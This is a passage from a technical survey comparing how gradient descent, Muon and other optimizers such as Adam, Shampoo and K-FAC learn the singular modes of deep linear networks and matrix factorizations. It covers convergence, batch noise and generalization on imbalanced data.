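Under gradient flow, the conservation of balance rules out unlimited growth. The smoothed spectral flow has no known conservation law of this kind. For factors that are single numbers, Kang and colleagues show that the smoothed flow conserves no polynomial in the weights apart from constants. A penalty on squared weights keeps the factors bounded and so guarantees convergence, but it changes the solution. With a penalty of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), every singular value of the best solution is lower than its target by λ, or zero if the target is smaller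 than λ.

If the smoothed flow reaches a global minimum and the target's singular values are distinct, the loss falls exponentially. Exact flattening reaches a global minimum in finite time if it converges and the gradients keep full rank.

### How the factors align

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, look more closely at how alignment arises. They write the model as PQᵀ, where P corresponds to A and Q to Bᵀ, and initialize both factors randomly at a scale α. They do not claim rigorous proofs. They derive alignment rates by approximately solving two very small models, then compare the results with simulations of larger ones.

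The factors have to align with each other and with the target. If the hidden layer is wider than the target, the slow part is alignment between the factors. The small model for this case has a single number m as its target and represents it by the dot product of two vectors p and q. Flattening a vector only rescales it to length one, so while p·q is below m,

dp/dt = q/‖q‖, dq/dt = p/‖p‖.

If both vectors have length x and the angle between them is θ, the area of the parallelogram they span, x² sin θ, stays constant. So sin² θ falls like 1/x⁴, and since x soon grows at speed one, it falls like (t/α)⁻⁴ over time. Two vectors that start perpendicular are within 0.6° of each other once they have grown to ten times their initial length. The time to align is therefore proportional to α, whereas under gradient flow it does not depend on α.

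If the hidden layer is narrower than the target, alignment with the target is the slow part. The small model is now a single vector p, with the product ppᵀ trained to match a 2 × 2 target with singular values s and 1. The gradient has only one singular value, so flattening cannot equalize the two target directions. The strong component of p grows like t and the weak one like α(t/α)^(1/s). The squared sine of the angle between p and the strong direction therefore falls like

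(t/α)^(−2(1−1/s)).

Reducing it by a factor of 100 takes a run about 22 times as long for s = 4 and about 10¹¹ times as long for s = 1.1. A narrow hidden layer thus brings back the competition between modes that flattening otherwise removes.

Rhee and colleagues found in simulations that both kinds of alignment happen quickly when the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the target. They also note that if the learning rate η is larger than α, the first step brings the weights to size η with little change in alignment, so η replaces α in both formulas.

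The predicted rates matched simulations on 128 × 128 targets with 32 strong modes above background noise. On a target with singular values 10, 5, 3.3 and so on, the narrow network followed a power law only late in training. Alignment was then slowest between the last mode the network could represent and the first one it could not.

### What Muon conserves after alignment

Once the factors are aligned, each singular value of P and Q grows by η per step until its mode reaches the target. As with an aligned start, this conserves the difference p − q between a mode's two strengths. In matrix form, the conserved quantity is

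√(PᵀP) − √(QᵀQ),

where √(PᵀP) is the symmetric matrix with the singular values of P and its input singular vectors on both sides. This law holds only after alignment, whereas gradient flow conserves PᵀP − QᵀQ from the start. It is compatible with the result of Kang and colleagues on polynomials, because for single numbers the conserved quantity is |p| − |q|, which is not a polynomial.

The two laws leave different amounts of imbalance. If an aligned mode with target 4 starts with strengths of 0.003 and 0.001, spectral flow keeps their difference of 0.002 and ends at about 2.001 and 1.999. Gradient flow keeps the difference of their squares, 0.000008, and ends with strengths that differ by only 0.000002. Both solutions are almost balanced, and a smaller start brings them closer to balance.

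Rhee and colleagues checked this on square and rectangular targets and with a narrow hidden layer, using exact gradients. The final imbalance fell steadily with α in every case. Ten steps of the cubic Newton–Schulz iteration gave the same result as exact flattening.

### Oscillation and traps

With finite steps of constant size, the modes oscillate around their targets, as they do in a single matrix. The loss cannot diverge as it can under gradient descent with too large a learning rate, but the learning rate has to decrease for the loss to approach zero.

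Rhee and colleagues give a short proof that halving the learning rate at every step is enough for an aligned and balanced mode near its target s to converge. Suppose a factor's strength is within the previous step size, η, of its final value √s. The next step has size η/2 and moves towards √s, so it ends at most η/2 away. The same argument applies to each later step, so the error shrinks at least as fast as the learning rate. If halving starts too early, the mode may never reach its target, because steps of η, η/2, η/4 and so on cover a total distance of less than 2η.

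Oscillation can also trap a mode near zero. Suppose a mode has strengths p = −0.00105 and q = 0.00135 and a positive target. Each strength moves in the direction of the other's sign. With a learning rate of 0.001, the pair (p, q) moves to (−0.00005, 0.00035), then to (0.00095, −0.00065), and then alternates between these two points forever. The sum p + q stays at 0.0003 while the signs differ, so the region where both strengths are positive is narrow, and these steps jump over it. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the steps are small enough to land in that region, so both strengths are positive after 11 steps and the mode grows normally. A very wide hidden layer also makes traps less likely, since random vectors in it rarely point in opposite directions.

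### Alignment in two steps

Rhee and colleagues use these properties to design a learning-rate schedule that almost completely aligns the weights in two steps. The schedule requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the target and small starting factors whose rows, in the target's basis, are perpendicular and have length α.

At the start, the gradient for P is −MQ. In the target's basis, M only rescales the perpendicular rows of Q, and flattening undoes the rescaling. The first step, with learning rate α, therefore replaces both P and Q with P + Q, so the factors now match. The second step is so large that the earlier weights hardly matter. Both factors become approximately η times the same matrix with perpendicular unit rows, so their product has the target's singular vectors and every mode has strength η². After that, the learning rate halves at every step.

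Rhee and colleagues tested the schedule on a 25 × 25 target with singular values from 1 down to 0.17 and α = 0.0001. The second step, of size 0.707, brought every mode to about 0.5. By the halving argument, 14 further steps bring each factor's singular values to within about 0.00004 of their final values. They present this as a proof of concept and do not recommend the schedule for general use.

### Proven convergence rates

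Gradient descent slows down as the target's condition number κ grows, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value. The strongest mode limits the learning rate, so the weakest mode needs a number of steps proportional to κ. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* that Muon without momentum avoids this dependence when it trains PPᵀ to match a symmetric target with no negative eigenvalues.

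Their learning rate after t steps is C√s₁ρᵗ, where s₁ is the largest singular value of the target and C is a random number between 1 and 2, which prevents a mode from landing exactly on zero. If P has at least as many columns as rows and starts with perpendicular rows of equal, not too large, length, the error is at most ε after

ln(8s₁/ε)/(1 − ρ)

steps, for any ρ from ½ up to but not including 1. With ρ = ½, an error of one millionth of s₁ takes 32 steps, whatever κ is. The weakest mode can be smaller than this error, though. Learning it to a fixed percentage requires ε to shrink like s₁/κ, so a κ that is a thousand times larger adds about 14 steps. This is still very little compared with a thousandfold increase for gradient descent.

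For a narrower P, the theorem requires a sufficiently small random start and a newly drawn C at every step, and it holds with probability at least 0.99. The proof does not explain how two separate factors align, because this model uses the same matrix P for both. Ma and colleagues construct targets for which sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, takes at least (κ − 1)/4 steps.

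### Comparisons with tuned learning rates

In simulations by Ma and colleagues on 100 × 100 targets of rank two, Muon reached machine precision within a few hundred to a few thousand steps for κ up to 625, while gradient descent slowed considerably. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) tuned each method's learning rate separately and got a less favourable result for Muon. They tried 25 learning rates on most problems, ran each for up to 3,000 steps, and lowered the rate when progress stalled. The table gives some of the best final losses.

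| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix, κ = 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Whole matrix, κ = 125 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole matrix, κ = 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
| 20% of entries, κ = 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% of entries, κ = 625 | 0.0098 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Nonnegative factors, rank 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0061 | 0.48 |

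At κ = 625, Muon does far better than gradient descent, which agrees with the theory. At smaller κ, gradient descent has enough time to converge and ends with a lower loss than Muon. This may be because Muon oscillates. Its error cannot fall much below the scale set by its learning rate, so its final loss depends on how quickly the schedule lowers that rate, whereas gradient descent's steps shrink as the gradient does.

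AdamW's advantage over Muon on the whole-matrix problem is harder to reconcile with the theory. The lower bound for sign descent does not cover AdamW, which uses momentum and adapts its step sizes. Muon's approximate orthogonalization is not the only cause, because in a separate test with κ = 10,000, AdamW also outperformed exact flattening without momentum on most of the target spectra that Parviz and colleagues tried.

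They propose that AdamW finds the target's singular vectors faster and in the right order. When they compared the model's individual singular vectors with those of a smooth target, the match improved steadily under AdamW, while under Muon the vectors looked almost random for about 1,500 steps. But equal growth would produce this pattern even in a perfectly aligned model, because the product's individual singular vectors are almost arbitrary when its singular values are nearly equal. Rhee and colleagues avoid this problem by treating such modes as a group when they measure alignment.

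When the factors could not contain negative entries, Muon had the lowest loss in five of six settings and nearly tied with AdamW in the sixth. Parviz and colleagues suggest that flattened updates make columns less likely to duplicate one another. Muon's advantage disappeared on a smoother nonnegative target. For products of nonnegative factors with a clean low-rank target, AdamW was best at small depths, but with six factors Muon's error was roughly 10 to 100 times lower than every other method's.

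## Adam, Shampoo, K-FAC and small-batch noise

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, put gradient descent, Muon and several other optimizers into one equation for an aligned mode. Suppose L balanced layers each have strength a in the mode, and the optimizer changes each layer at the rate da/dt = −z. Since σ = a^L,

dσ/dt = −Lσ^(1−1/L) z.

The factor Lσ^(1−1/L) comes from the product of layers and is the same for every optimizer. The optimizer sets z, which it computes from the layer's gradient component, g = (σ − s)σ^(1−1/L). Gradient descent uses z = g, which gives the usual equation for L layers. The other choices are:

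- SignGD, or sign descent, uses z = sign(g). Exact Muon has the same z in this model.
- Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Without the averaging, z = g/(|g| + ε), where the stabilizer ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
- Shampoo divides the gradient by matrices built from all past gradients. For an aligned mode, z = g/d, where d² starts at d₀² and grows at rate g².
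- K-FAC divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature in each layer. For an aligned mode this curvature is σ^(2−2/L), so z = g/(σ^(2−2/L) + λ). The constant λ, called damping, keeps the division stable.

The table applies these rules to the running example with two layers. The last column shows an extra mode that starts at 0.01 but has no signal, so its target is zero. Learning rates differ between rows, so times are comparable only within a row.

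| Optimizer | Strong mode halfway | Weak mode halfway | Mode without signal falls to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.75 | 2.30 | 4,950 |
| SignGD, exact Muon | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Adam, ε = 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 495 |
| Adam, ε = 1 | 2.06 | 2.90 | 4,950 |
| K-FAC, λ = 0 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.3 |
| K-FAC, λ = 1 | 1.09 | 2.64 | 4,952 |
| Shampoo, d₀ = 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| Shampoo, d₀ = 1 | 1.04 | 2.37 | 4,950 |

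### How stabilizers bring back slow growth

Without damping, K-FAC cancels the effect of depth. The equation becomes dσ/dt = L(s − σ), which is equal relative growth at any number of layers. Damping changes this in a simple way. The time a mode needs to cover a short distance is the distance divided by its speed, and for K-FAC one over the speed is a sum of two terms. Adding up the short distances gives

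time with damping = time without damping + λ × time under gradient descent.

The same argument for Adam gives

time under Adam = time under SignGD + ε × time under gradient descent.

Sabanayagam and Lucey prove both identities for any start and end point below the target. Gradient descent takes longer for weaker signals, so a larger ε or λ delays the weak mode more than the strong one. In the running example, the weak mode gets halfway before the strong one under Adam only when ε is below about 0.46.

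The stabilizer ε matters when the gradient is small compared with it. With two layers, the weak mode's gradient component never exceeds 0.38, while the strong mode's reaches 3.08. So at ε = 1, the weak mode behaves much as it would under gradient descent, but the strong mode behaves more like SignGD for part of the run.

The gradients of deep products can be far smaller than Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, in which case ε slows a mode's growth. With ten layers and a signal of 1, ε adds about 0.1 to the mode's waiting time if each layer starts at 0.1. If each starts at 0.05, it adds about 32, whereas SignGD would need less than 1 for all of the mode's growth. For any fixed ε above zero and at least two layers, the delay grows without limit as the starting value approaches zero.

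K-FAC's damping λ dominates for modes whose singular value σ is small enough that σ^(2−2/L) is below λ. With four layers (L = 4) and λ = 0.005, these are the modes with σ below about 0.03. They grow as they would under gradient descent, but faster by a factor of 1/λ. Larger modes approach their targets at the undamped rate.

### Shampoo's accumulated gradients

Shampoo's denominator d depends on the whole history of a mode, but Sabanayagam and Lucey found a way to eliminate the history. The denominator changes at rate g²/(2d) and the mode at rate −Lσ^(1−1/L)g/d. Dividing one by the other gives dd/dσ = (s − σ)/(2L), and therefore

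d = d₀ + [(s − σ₀)² − (s − σ)²]/(4L).

While d is still close to d₀, the mode follows gradient descent with its speed divided by d₀. Once the accumulated part dominates, and as long as σ is well above its start and well below its target, d is approximately sσ/(2L). The speed is then

dσ/dt ≈ 2L²σ^(1−2/L).

The signal strength cancels because a stronger signal increases both the gradients and the denominator. With two layers, every mode of the end-to-end matrix grows at a speed of about 8. This explains the row with d₀ = 0.001, where the weak mode grows by 0.5 in time 0.07 and the strong mode by 2 in time 0.29. The results in the row with d₀ = 1 stay close to those of gradient descent.

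### Settling at a target and vanishing without one

Near a nonzero target, gradient descent shrinks the remaining error exponentially at rate Ls^(2−2/L). With two layers, this rate is 8 for the strong mode and 2 for the weak one. With undamped K-FAC, both modes converge at rate 2. With Shampoo and a small d₀, the rate is about 4 for the strong mode and about 16 for the weak one. Adam with a positive ε also converges exponentially near the target, unlike SignGD.

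Gradient descent is slow both to raise weak modes and to remove unsupported ones, which have no signal, while SignGD does both quickly. Under SignGD flow, the unsupported mode reaches exactly zero at t = 0.1. With finite steps of size η, it would oscillate at an end-to-end strength below about η². Because an optimizer can quickly grow weak modes and also quickly remove unsupported ones, Sabanayagam and Lucey argue against ranking optimizers on a single scale of low-rank bias.

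Stabilizers also bring back the slow decay. Undamped K-FAC removes the mode exponentially, but with damping and at least two layers, the decay ends in the same slow tail as under gradient descent. In Shampoo, past gradients slow a mode's removal. A mode that received large gradients before its signal disappeared starts decaying with a large d₀, and the decay time is roughly proportional to d₀.

### What the common equation assumes

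The equation requires the layers to be balanced and aligned with the target, and the optimizer to keep them that way. Balance persists here because equal layers receive equal updates, but these optimizers do not conserve it in general.

For SignGD and Adam, alignment is a severe restriction because both act on individual matrix entries. The model covers them only if the singular vectors are the coordinate axes, so that all the matrices are diagonal. It does not cover, for example, a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1. All the entries are positive, so SignGD's update is a matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0. SignGD therefore moves only the stronger mode, while Muon would move both equally.

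The optimizers are also simplified. Adam and Muon have no momentum, and Shampoo accumulates past gradients without decay, although many practical versions use decaying averages. K-FAC damps each layer's curvature as a whole, whereas practical versions often damp its two factors separately.

Sabanayagam and Lucey tested the formulas on a 16 × 16 diagonal target with eight nonzero singular values between 0.12 and 1. The modes with nonzero singular values started at 0.001 and the other eight at 0.2. With four layers, the formulas predict that the speed of a small growing mode is proportional to σ^1.5 under gradient descent, σ^0.75 under Muon and σ⁰ under undamped K-FAC. For Shampoo, they predict that the exponent falls from 1.5 to 0.5 as gradients accumulate. The measured exponents matched these predictions. Shampoo's reversed settling order appeared with two layers but not with eight, where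 the accumulated part of the denominator is smaller relative to d₀. Because these runs satisfied the model's assumptions, they don't test how well those assumptions describe ordinary training.

Those assumptions did not hold in a regression problem with 64 inputs and outputs but only 32 examples. The inputs were not whitened, and the four layers started as scaled orthogonal matrices. The singular values still rose at well-separated times under gradient descent, closer together under Adam, and almost simultaneously under Muon. Many matrices would have fitted the data, but all the optimizers ended with nearly the same singular values. Optimizers that give the modes different relative speeds therefore don't always reach solutions with different spectra.

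### Why noise makes Muon's speed depend on the residual

All of these results use the gradient of the full dataset. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, whose gradient equals the full gradient plus noise. Noise with mean zero does not affect gradient descent's average step at a given point, but it changes Muon's because flattening is not linear.

Let r = s − σ be the residual of an aligned mode, and suppose that a batch shows r + ξ instead, where ξ is symmetric noise. The step goes up if r + ξ is positive and down if it is negative. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, the probability of an upward step is F(r), so the average step is

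F(r) − (1 − F(r)) = 2F(r) − 1.

When the noise is small, the sign is almost always right, so the average step is close to 1 for every mode. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν much larger than r, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, and the average step is approximately 0.8r/ν, which is proportional to r. At the start of the running example, both modes have an average step of 1 with ν = 0.1. With ν = 10, the averages are 0.31 and 0.08, close to the original ratio of four to one.

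*From Parallel to Sequential* uses this effect to explain how small batches can restore sequential learning under Muon. It assumes that the noise acts on each mode separately and that its variance is proportional to the loss. The noise then shrinks along with the residuals, so the approximation can hold for the whole run. After a change in the time scale that is common to all modes, two aligned layers follow

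dσ/dt = √σ(s − σ),

with the solution

σ(t) = s tanh²(½√s t + artanh√(σ₀/s)).

In the running example, the weak mode is at 0.23 when the strong one is halfway, compared with 1 under noise-free spectral flow and 0.04 under gradient flow. Noise therefore restores the order of learning, with the strong mode first, but not the long delays of gradient flow. As the initial size approaches zero, the time to get halfway becomes proportional to 1/√s, so the weak mode takes only twice as long as the strong one.

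With L layers, the factor √σ becomes σ^(1−1/L). As L grows, the right-hand side of the equation approaches σ(s − σ), which is the two-layer gradient flow up to a rescaling of time. Depth and noise together can therefore produce clearly separated stages.

Any symmetric noise with a smooth, positive density at zero has the same effect as Gaussian noise, because the slope of 2F(r) − 1 at zero is twice the noise density there. This includes Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance and can make ordinary stochastic gradient descent unstable. Muon's bounded steps limit the effect of extreme values.

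### Small batches in simulations and larger networks

In simulations with a 10 × 10 target of rank five, full-batch Muon learned the modes in parallel, while Muon with one example per batch learned them one after another. The delays were much longer than the two-layer equation predicts. *From Parallel to Sequential* suggests that this may be because its noise model ignores the low rank of real batch gradients. The single-example case supports this explanation, because each layer's gradient then has rank one, and flattening a rank-one matrix only rescales it. Muon therefore can't equalize the modes within a step, and the differences between them largely remain after averaging over examples.

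Noise can also change the final solution when many solutions fit the data. For diagonal layers that start near zero, the smoothed equation is a mirror flow whose potential has second derivative |σ|^(−(1−1/L)). Integrating twice gives a penalty proportional to |σ|^(1+1/L). The exponent is 3/2 for two layers and approaches 1 as L grows, which favours sparse solutions. In a test with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them truly nonzero, full-batch sign descent on 20 layers fitted the data with a dense solution. Small batches recovered the sparse solution, and so did added Gaussian or Cauchy noise. With two layers, noise helped but did not recover the true values exactly, as the penalty's weaker bias towards sparsity would suggest.

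Experiments on transformers also found higher effective rank at larger batch sizes. In an image model trained with Muon on ImageNet, the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determines attention, rose by roughly 42% from the smallest to the largest batch size. In a language model with 162 million parameters, a fourfold larger batch raised the total effective rank of the weight matrices by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate was increased in proportion. Because the language runs all used the same amount of text, those with larger batches took fewer steps, so noise may not be the only cause.

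### When the noise is small

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) studies noise that is small compared with every singular value of the gradient. An AI system wrote all but one section of the paper, and the human authors ask readers to scrutinize its proofs and interpretation.

For a square gradient with singular values gᵢ, small random noise disturbs the flattened update in proportion to

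S = Σ 1/(gᵢ + gⱼ)², summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

Pairs of weak components contribute most, because flattening enlarges them along with their noise. Beneventano and colleagues define a critical batch size at which the noise in a step is as large as the signal. Without momentum, it is 2ν²S/r for an r × r gradient, where ν² is the variance of each gradient entry for a single example. In a single-matrix version of the running example, the critical batch size starts at 0.08ν² and reaches 50ν² when both residuals have fallen to 0.1. A fixed batch therefore becomes less adequate late in training unless the noise also falls. Momentum with β = 0.95 multiplies the critical batch size by about 0.026. The paper's numerical checks confirm these formulas but do not test them as a rule for choosing batch sizes.

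Small noise of this kind does not restore sequential learning. In the 2 × 2 case, it rotates the flattened update by a small angle θ, which reduces the average speed of both modes by the same factor, the average of cos θ. Sequential learning returns only when the noise is large enough to reverse the sign of a component, which is why the noise in *From Parallel to Sequential* has to be large compared with the residuals.

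Beneventano and colleagues also ask how Muon moves among matrices that already fit the data. The gradient is zero there, so they replace the flattened gradient with the flattened weight matrix and keep only the part of the step that leaves the fit unchanged. Each singular value then shrinks at a rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the measurements. The spectrum becomes flatter if the large values shrink fast enough relative to the small ones, but if values of 4 and 1 shrink at the same speed, their ratio grows.

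This model doesn't support the paper's conclusion that Muon favours flat spectra rather than a small nuclear norm. For a matrix UΣVᵀ with positive singular values, the gradient of the nuclear norm is UVᵀ, the flattened weight matrix, so the modelled flow is steepest descent on the nuclear norm among the solutions. The experiments are better evidence for the conclusion, because Muon ended with nuclear norms 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible value on ten small matrix-recovery problems. This suggests that actual training did not follow the modelled flow.

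### Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps the order

Without flattening, noise has a milder effect. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, treat the batch noise as a random force in continuous time. They assume whitened Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and layers that stay balanced and aligned. Each mode then follows its own random equation. With learning rate η and batch size b, the variance of its random movement per unit of time is

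(η/b) L² (2(s − σ)² + ν²) σ^(4−4/L),

where ν² is now the variance of noise in the labels. If the labels are exact, the random movement vanishes both at σ = 0 and at the target. It is largest at half the target for two layers and at 60% of it for four. A peak in the noise therefore shows that the network is in the middle of learning a mode.

In experiments with six layers and small starting weights, Corlouer and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent learned five modes in the same order as full-batch gradient descent but took longer. The order stayed the same even though balance and alignment held only approximately.

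Their theory does not explain the longer training time. Fluctuating growth contributes to it by compounding more slowly than steady growth with the same average. A 30% gain followed by a 10% loss gives 17%, while two gains of 10% give 21%. For two aligned layers, the fluctuations lower a mode's typical early growth rate from 2s to about 2s(1 − ηs/b), according to a short calculation. This is a reduction of only 1% when s = 1, η = 0.01 and the batch size b is 1. The continuous model also does not reproduce much of the timing. In one comparison, its simulation learned all modes in about 30 units of time, while actual stochastic gradient descent took about 200.

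Without label noise, the model predicts that each mode settles exactly at its target. Label noise keeps each mode fluctuating, with a variance of about (η/2b)Lν²s^(2−2/L), so stronger modes fluctuate more.

### Label noise lowers the rank of the weights

These fluctuations can change the weights long after the network has fitted the data. *SGD vs GD*, by Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, studies two-layer networks in which every training step adds fresh Gaussian noise to the labels. The matrix Θ holds the weights of both layers side by side, with one row per hidden unit. Gradient flow has the form dΘ/dt = ΘJ, where J has zeros on its diagonal. The logarithm of det(ΘᵀΘ) changes at a rate of twice the trace of J, which is zero, so the determinant is constant. If Θ starts with full column rank, gradient flow can make some of its singular values very small, but it never lowers the rank.

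With label noise of variance δ, the determinant instead shrinks like

e^(−2ηδkvt),

where k is the number of outputs and v the total variance of the inputs. The weights move randomly, but the determinant follows this curve exactly. The extra decay comes from the second-order effect of the noise. Each random change has zero trace, so its first-order effect on the determinant vanishes, while its square has a positive trace and always lowers the logarithm.

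A vanishing determinant implies only that at least one direction is disappearing relative to the others. It doesn't reveal how many, and it says nothing about networks with fewer hidden units than inputs and outputs combined, since their determinant is zero from the start. For a single output and whitened inputs, Varre and colleagues therefore derive an equation for the squared singular values of the first layer. For two such values x > y, it contains the term

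(xq² + yp²)/(x − y),

where p and q are the output layer's weights along the corresponding directions. This term raises x and lowers y by the same amount, and it becomes stronger as the two values approach each other. Label noise thus pushes the first layer's modes apart, while the end-to-end matrix, which has only one output, has a single mode throughout.

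## Whether learning all modes at once helps or harms generalization

Equal-speed learning can make a model better or worse on new data, depending on whether the weak modes contain real but rare patterns or mostly noise. The weak mode in the running example could be either. If a two-layer model stops training at a loss of 0.41, its singular values are 3.89 and 0.10 under gradient flow, and 3.09 and 1.00 under spectral flow.

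### The same path with a useful and a useless weak mode

Suppose first that the weak mode is a rare class. If 16 training examples belong to one class and one to another, the label matrix has singular values 4 and 1, the square roots of the class sizes. Averaged over all 17 examples, the two models have the same loss. If both classes count equally, the loss is the average of ½(1 − σᵢ/sᵢ)² over the modes. Spectral flow then has a far lower loss, because gradient flow has barely begun to learn the rare class.

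If the weak mode is pure noise, the true matrix has singular values 4 and 0. The test loss on new inputs with identity covariance is then ½[(4 − σ₁)² + σ₂²] plus a constant. Spectral flow learns the noise completely before it finishes learning the signal.

| | Two-layer gradient flow | Spectral flow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak mode is signal: class-balanced loss when training stops | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| Weak mode is noise: test loss when training stops | 0.01 | 0.91 |
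| Weak mode is noise: lowest test loss at any time | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Weak mode is noise: test loss at convergence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A better stopping time would not help spectral flow in the noisy case, since its test loss is lowest at the very end.

Real modes usually mix signal and noise. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, calculate the mixture for a large low-rank matrix observed with random noise. If there are as many outputs as inputs, and units are chosen so that the noise alone has singular values between 0 and 2, a true mode of strength s does not show up in the data when s is at most 1. A stronger mode appears with strength s + 1/s, and the overlap between its observed and true singular vectors is 1 − 1/s².

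Learning a mode of true strength s up to strength σ changes the squared test error by σ² − 2σs(1 − 1/s²). Learning it completely, to its observed strength σ = s + 1/s, lowers the error only if s is above √3, about 1.73. For example, completely learning a mode of true strength 4, which appears as 4.25, lowers the error, while completely learning one of true strength 1.5, which appears as 2.17, raises it. Two-layer gradient flow learns the larger observed modes first, so training can stop before it has learned most of the harmful ones. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) builds on this result to argue that gradient noise can improve generalization by keeping some weak modes from ever growing.

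### When weak modes carry rare classes

In the Gaussian classification model of Vasudeva and colleagues, the weak modes are useful. Each of the k classes has its own mode, and rarer classes have weaker ones. If the class means have length μ and the inputs scatter around them with variance ν², the expected squared loss on class c is

L_c = ½(1 − μσ_c)² + ½ν² Σⱼ σⱼ².

The first term falls only when the class's own mode grows. The second term comes from the scatter of the inputs, and every mode adds to it for all classes.

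Their theorem compares gradient flow and spectral flow on a single matrix that starts at zero. Let R = μ²/ν² be the signal-to-noise ratio, and suppose μ is at least 1, k is at least 3μ, and the rarest class has frequency at most 1/(5R + 6k). Until spectral flow has fitted the rarest class, its class-balanced loss at time t is at least μt/2 lower than gradient flow's, and its loss on the rarest class is at least μt/4 lower. A similar theorem covers normalized gradient flow.

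The frequency condition is strict. In the earlier example with 50%, 30% and 20% classes, R is 8, and the theorem would require the rarest class to make up at most 1.7% of the data. Comparing the methods at equal times also favours spectral flow, because it moves √k times as far per unit of time as normalized gradient flow. Its advantage is smaller per unit of distance. For the three classes, it initially grows the rarest mode 1.8 times as fast by this measure, but lowers the class-balanced loss only 7% faster.

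The advantage vanishes at convergence because the expected squared loss has a single minimum, which both flows reach. In the three-class example, spectral flow's loss on the rarest class falls to 0.145 at t = 0.615, when it has fitted that class. The loss then rises to 0.169 as the other modes keep growing and add to the scatter term. Gradient flow approaches 0.169 from above, so stopping spectral flow early gives a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient flow ever reaches. For the class-balanced loss, spectral flow's advantage is almost entirely speed, since its lowest value is 0.139 and both flows end at 0.141.

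With cross-entropy, the methods no longer reach the same final solution. Vasudeva and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 samples from 20 classes, with class frequencies proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. When stopped early, spectral descent had higher class-balanced and worst-class test accuracy than normalized gradient descent or sign descent reached at any stopping point.

### Tests on imbalanced images

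Vasudeva and colleagues then tested Muon on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on red or green backgrounds. They trained a four-layer ReLU network to separate digits below 5 from the rest, and the background colour matched the correct answer in 99% of the training images. Colour dominated the strongest components of the images, and the digit's shape lay in weaker ones. They compared Muon with normalized momentum descent, which only rescales the averaged gradient, and with Signum, which keeps only the signs of its entries. Networks trained with all three methods were nearly perfect on test images with the usual colour. On images with the opposite colour, the network trained with Muon was more accurate than the other two, especially early in training.

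The class-imbalance experiments used CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10, five classes had 5,000 images each and the other five had 250, a ratio of 20 to 1. After one pass through the data, Muon correctly classified about 20% of the test images from the small classes, while the other two methods were below 10%. With equal class sizes, the three methods performed similarly at this stage. On CIFAR-100, Muon also matched or beat the other methods at every ratio from 1 to 20, but the ratio mattered less. All methods reached similar accuracy on the large classes.

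These Muon runs used only one Newton–Schulz step per update instead of the usual five, so they flattened the gradient only partly.

Muon's advantage over Adam was less consistent. Adam did better than Muon at fine-tuning a pretrained image network on the imbalanced CIFAR-10, and also on the worst-performing group in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The two performed similarly on a dataset of celebrity faces after enough training. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss also balanced learning on Colored-MNIST. Very early in training, normalized momentum descent with this reweighting outperformed Muon without it, but reweighting requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

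### Learning in sequence as a curriculum

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath argue that learning strong modes first can act as a curriculum. The model passes through simple solutions, which may reveal a structure it can reuse. They tested this idea in three small experiments.

In the first experiment, each MNIST image had an added bright pixel whose position identified the digit, so a convolutional network could use either the handwriting or the pixel. Tests on images without the pixel, or with the pixel of a different digit, showed which feature it had used. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied mainly on the handwriting for longer than the one trained with Muon, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. On test images with a misleading pixel, the final SGD model more often followed the handwriting, and the final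 Muon model more often followed the pixel.

Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking. Once the pixel became the stronger feature, SGD learned it first, while Muon still learned some of the handwriting alongside it. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

The second experiment used a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains. Each domain had its own encoder or decoder, and all shared a 64 × 64 hidden layer. The task was to map four symbols to four fixed vectors, but each input domain represented the symbols differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs of domains. SGD learned the correct map for all 49 pairs, with a hidden layer of approximate rank four. Spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher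 effective rank.

This is a matrix completion problem. The maps for all pairs form one 49 × 28 matrix, the data specify 14 of its 49 blocks, and the correct completion has rank four. A representation shared by all domains receives gradients from every training pair, so it grows fastest under gradient descent. Flattening removes this advantage, so separate solutions for individual pairs can grow just as fast.

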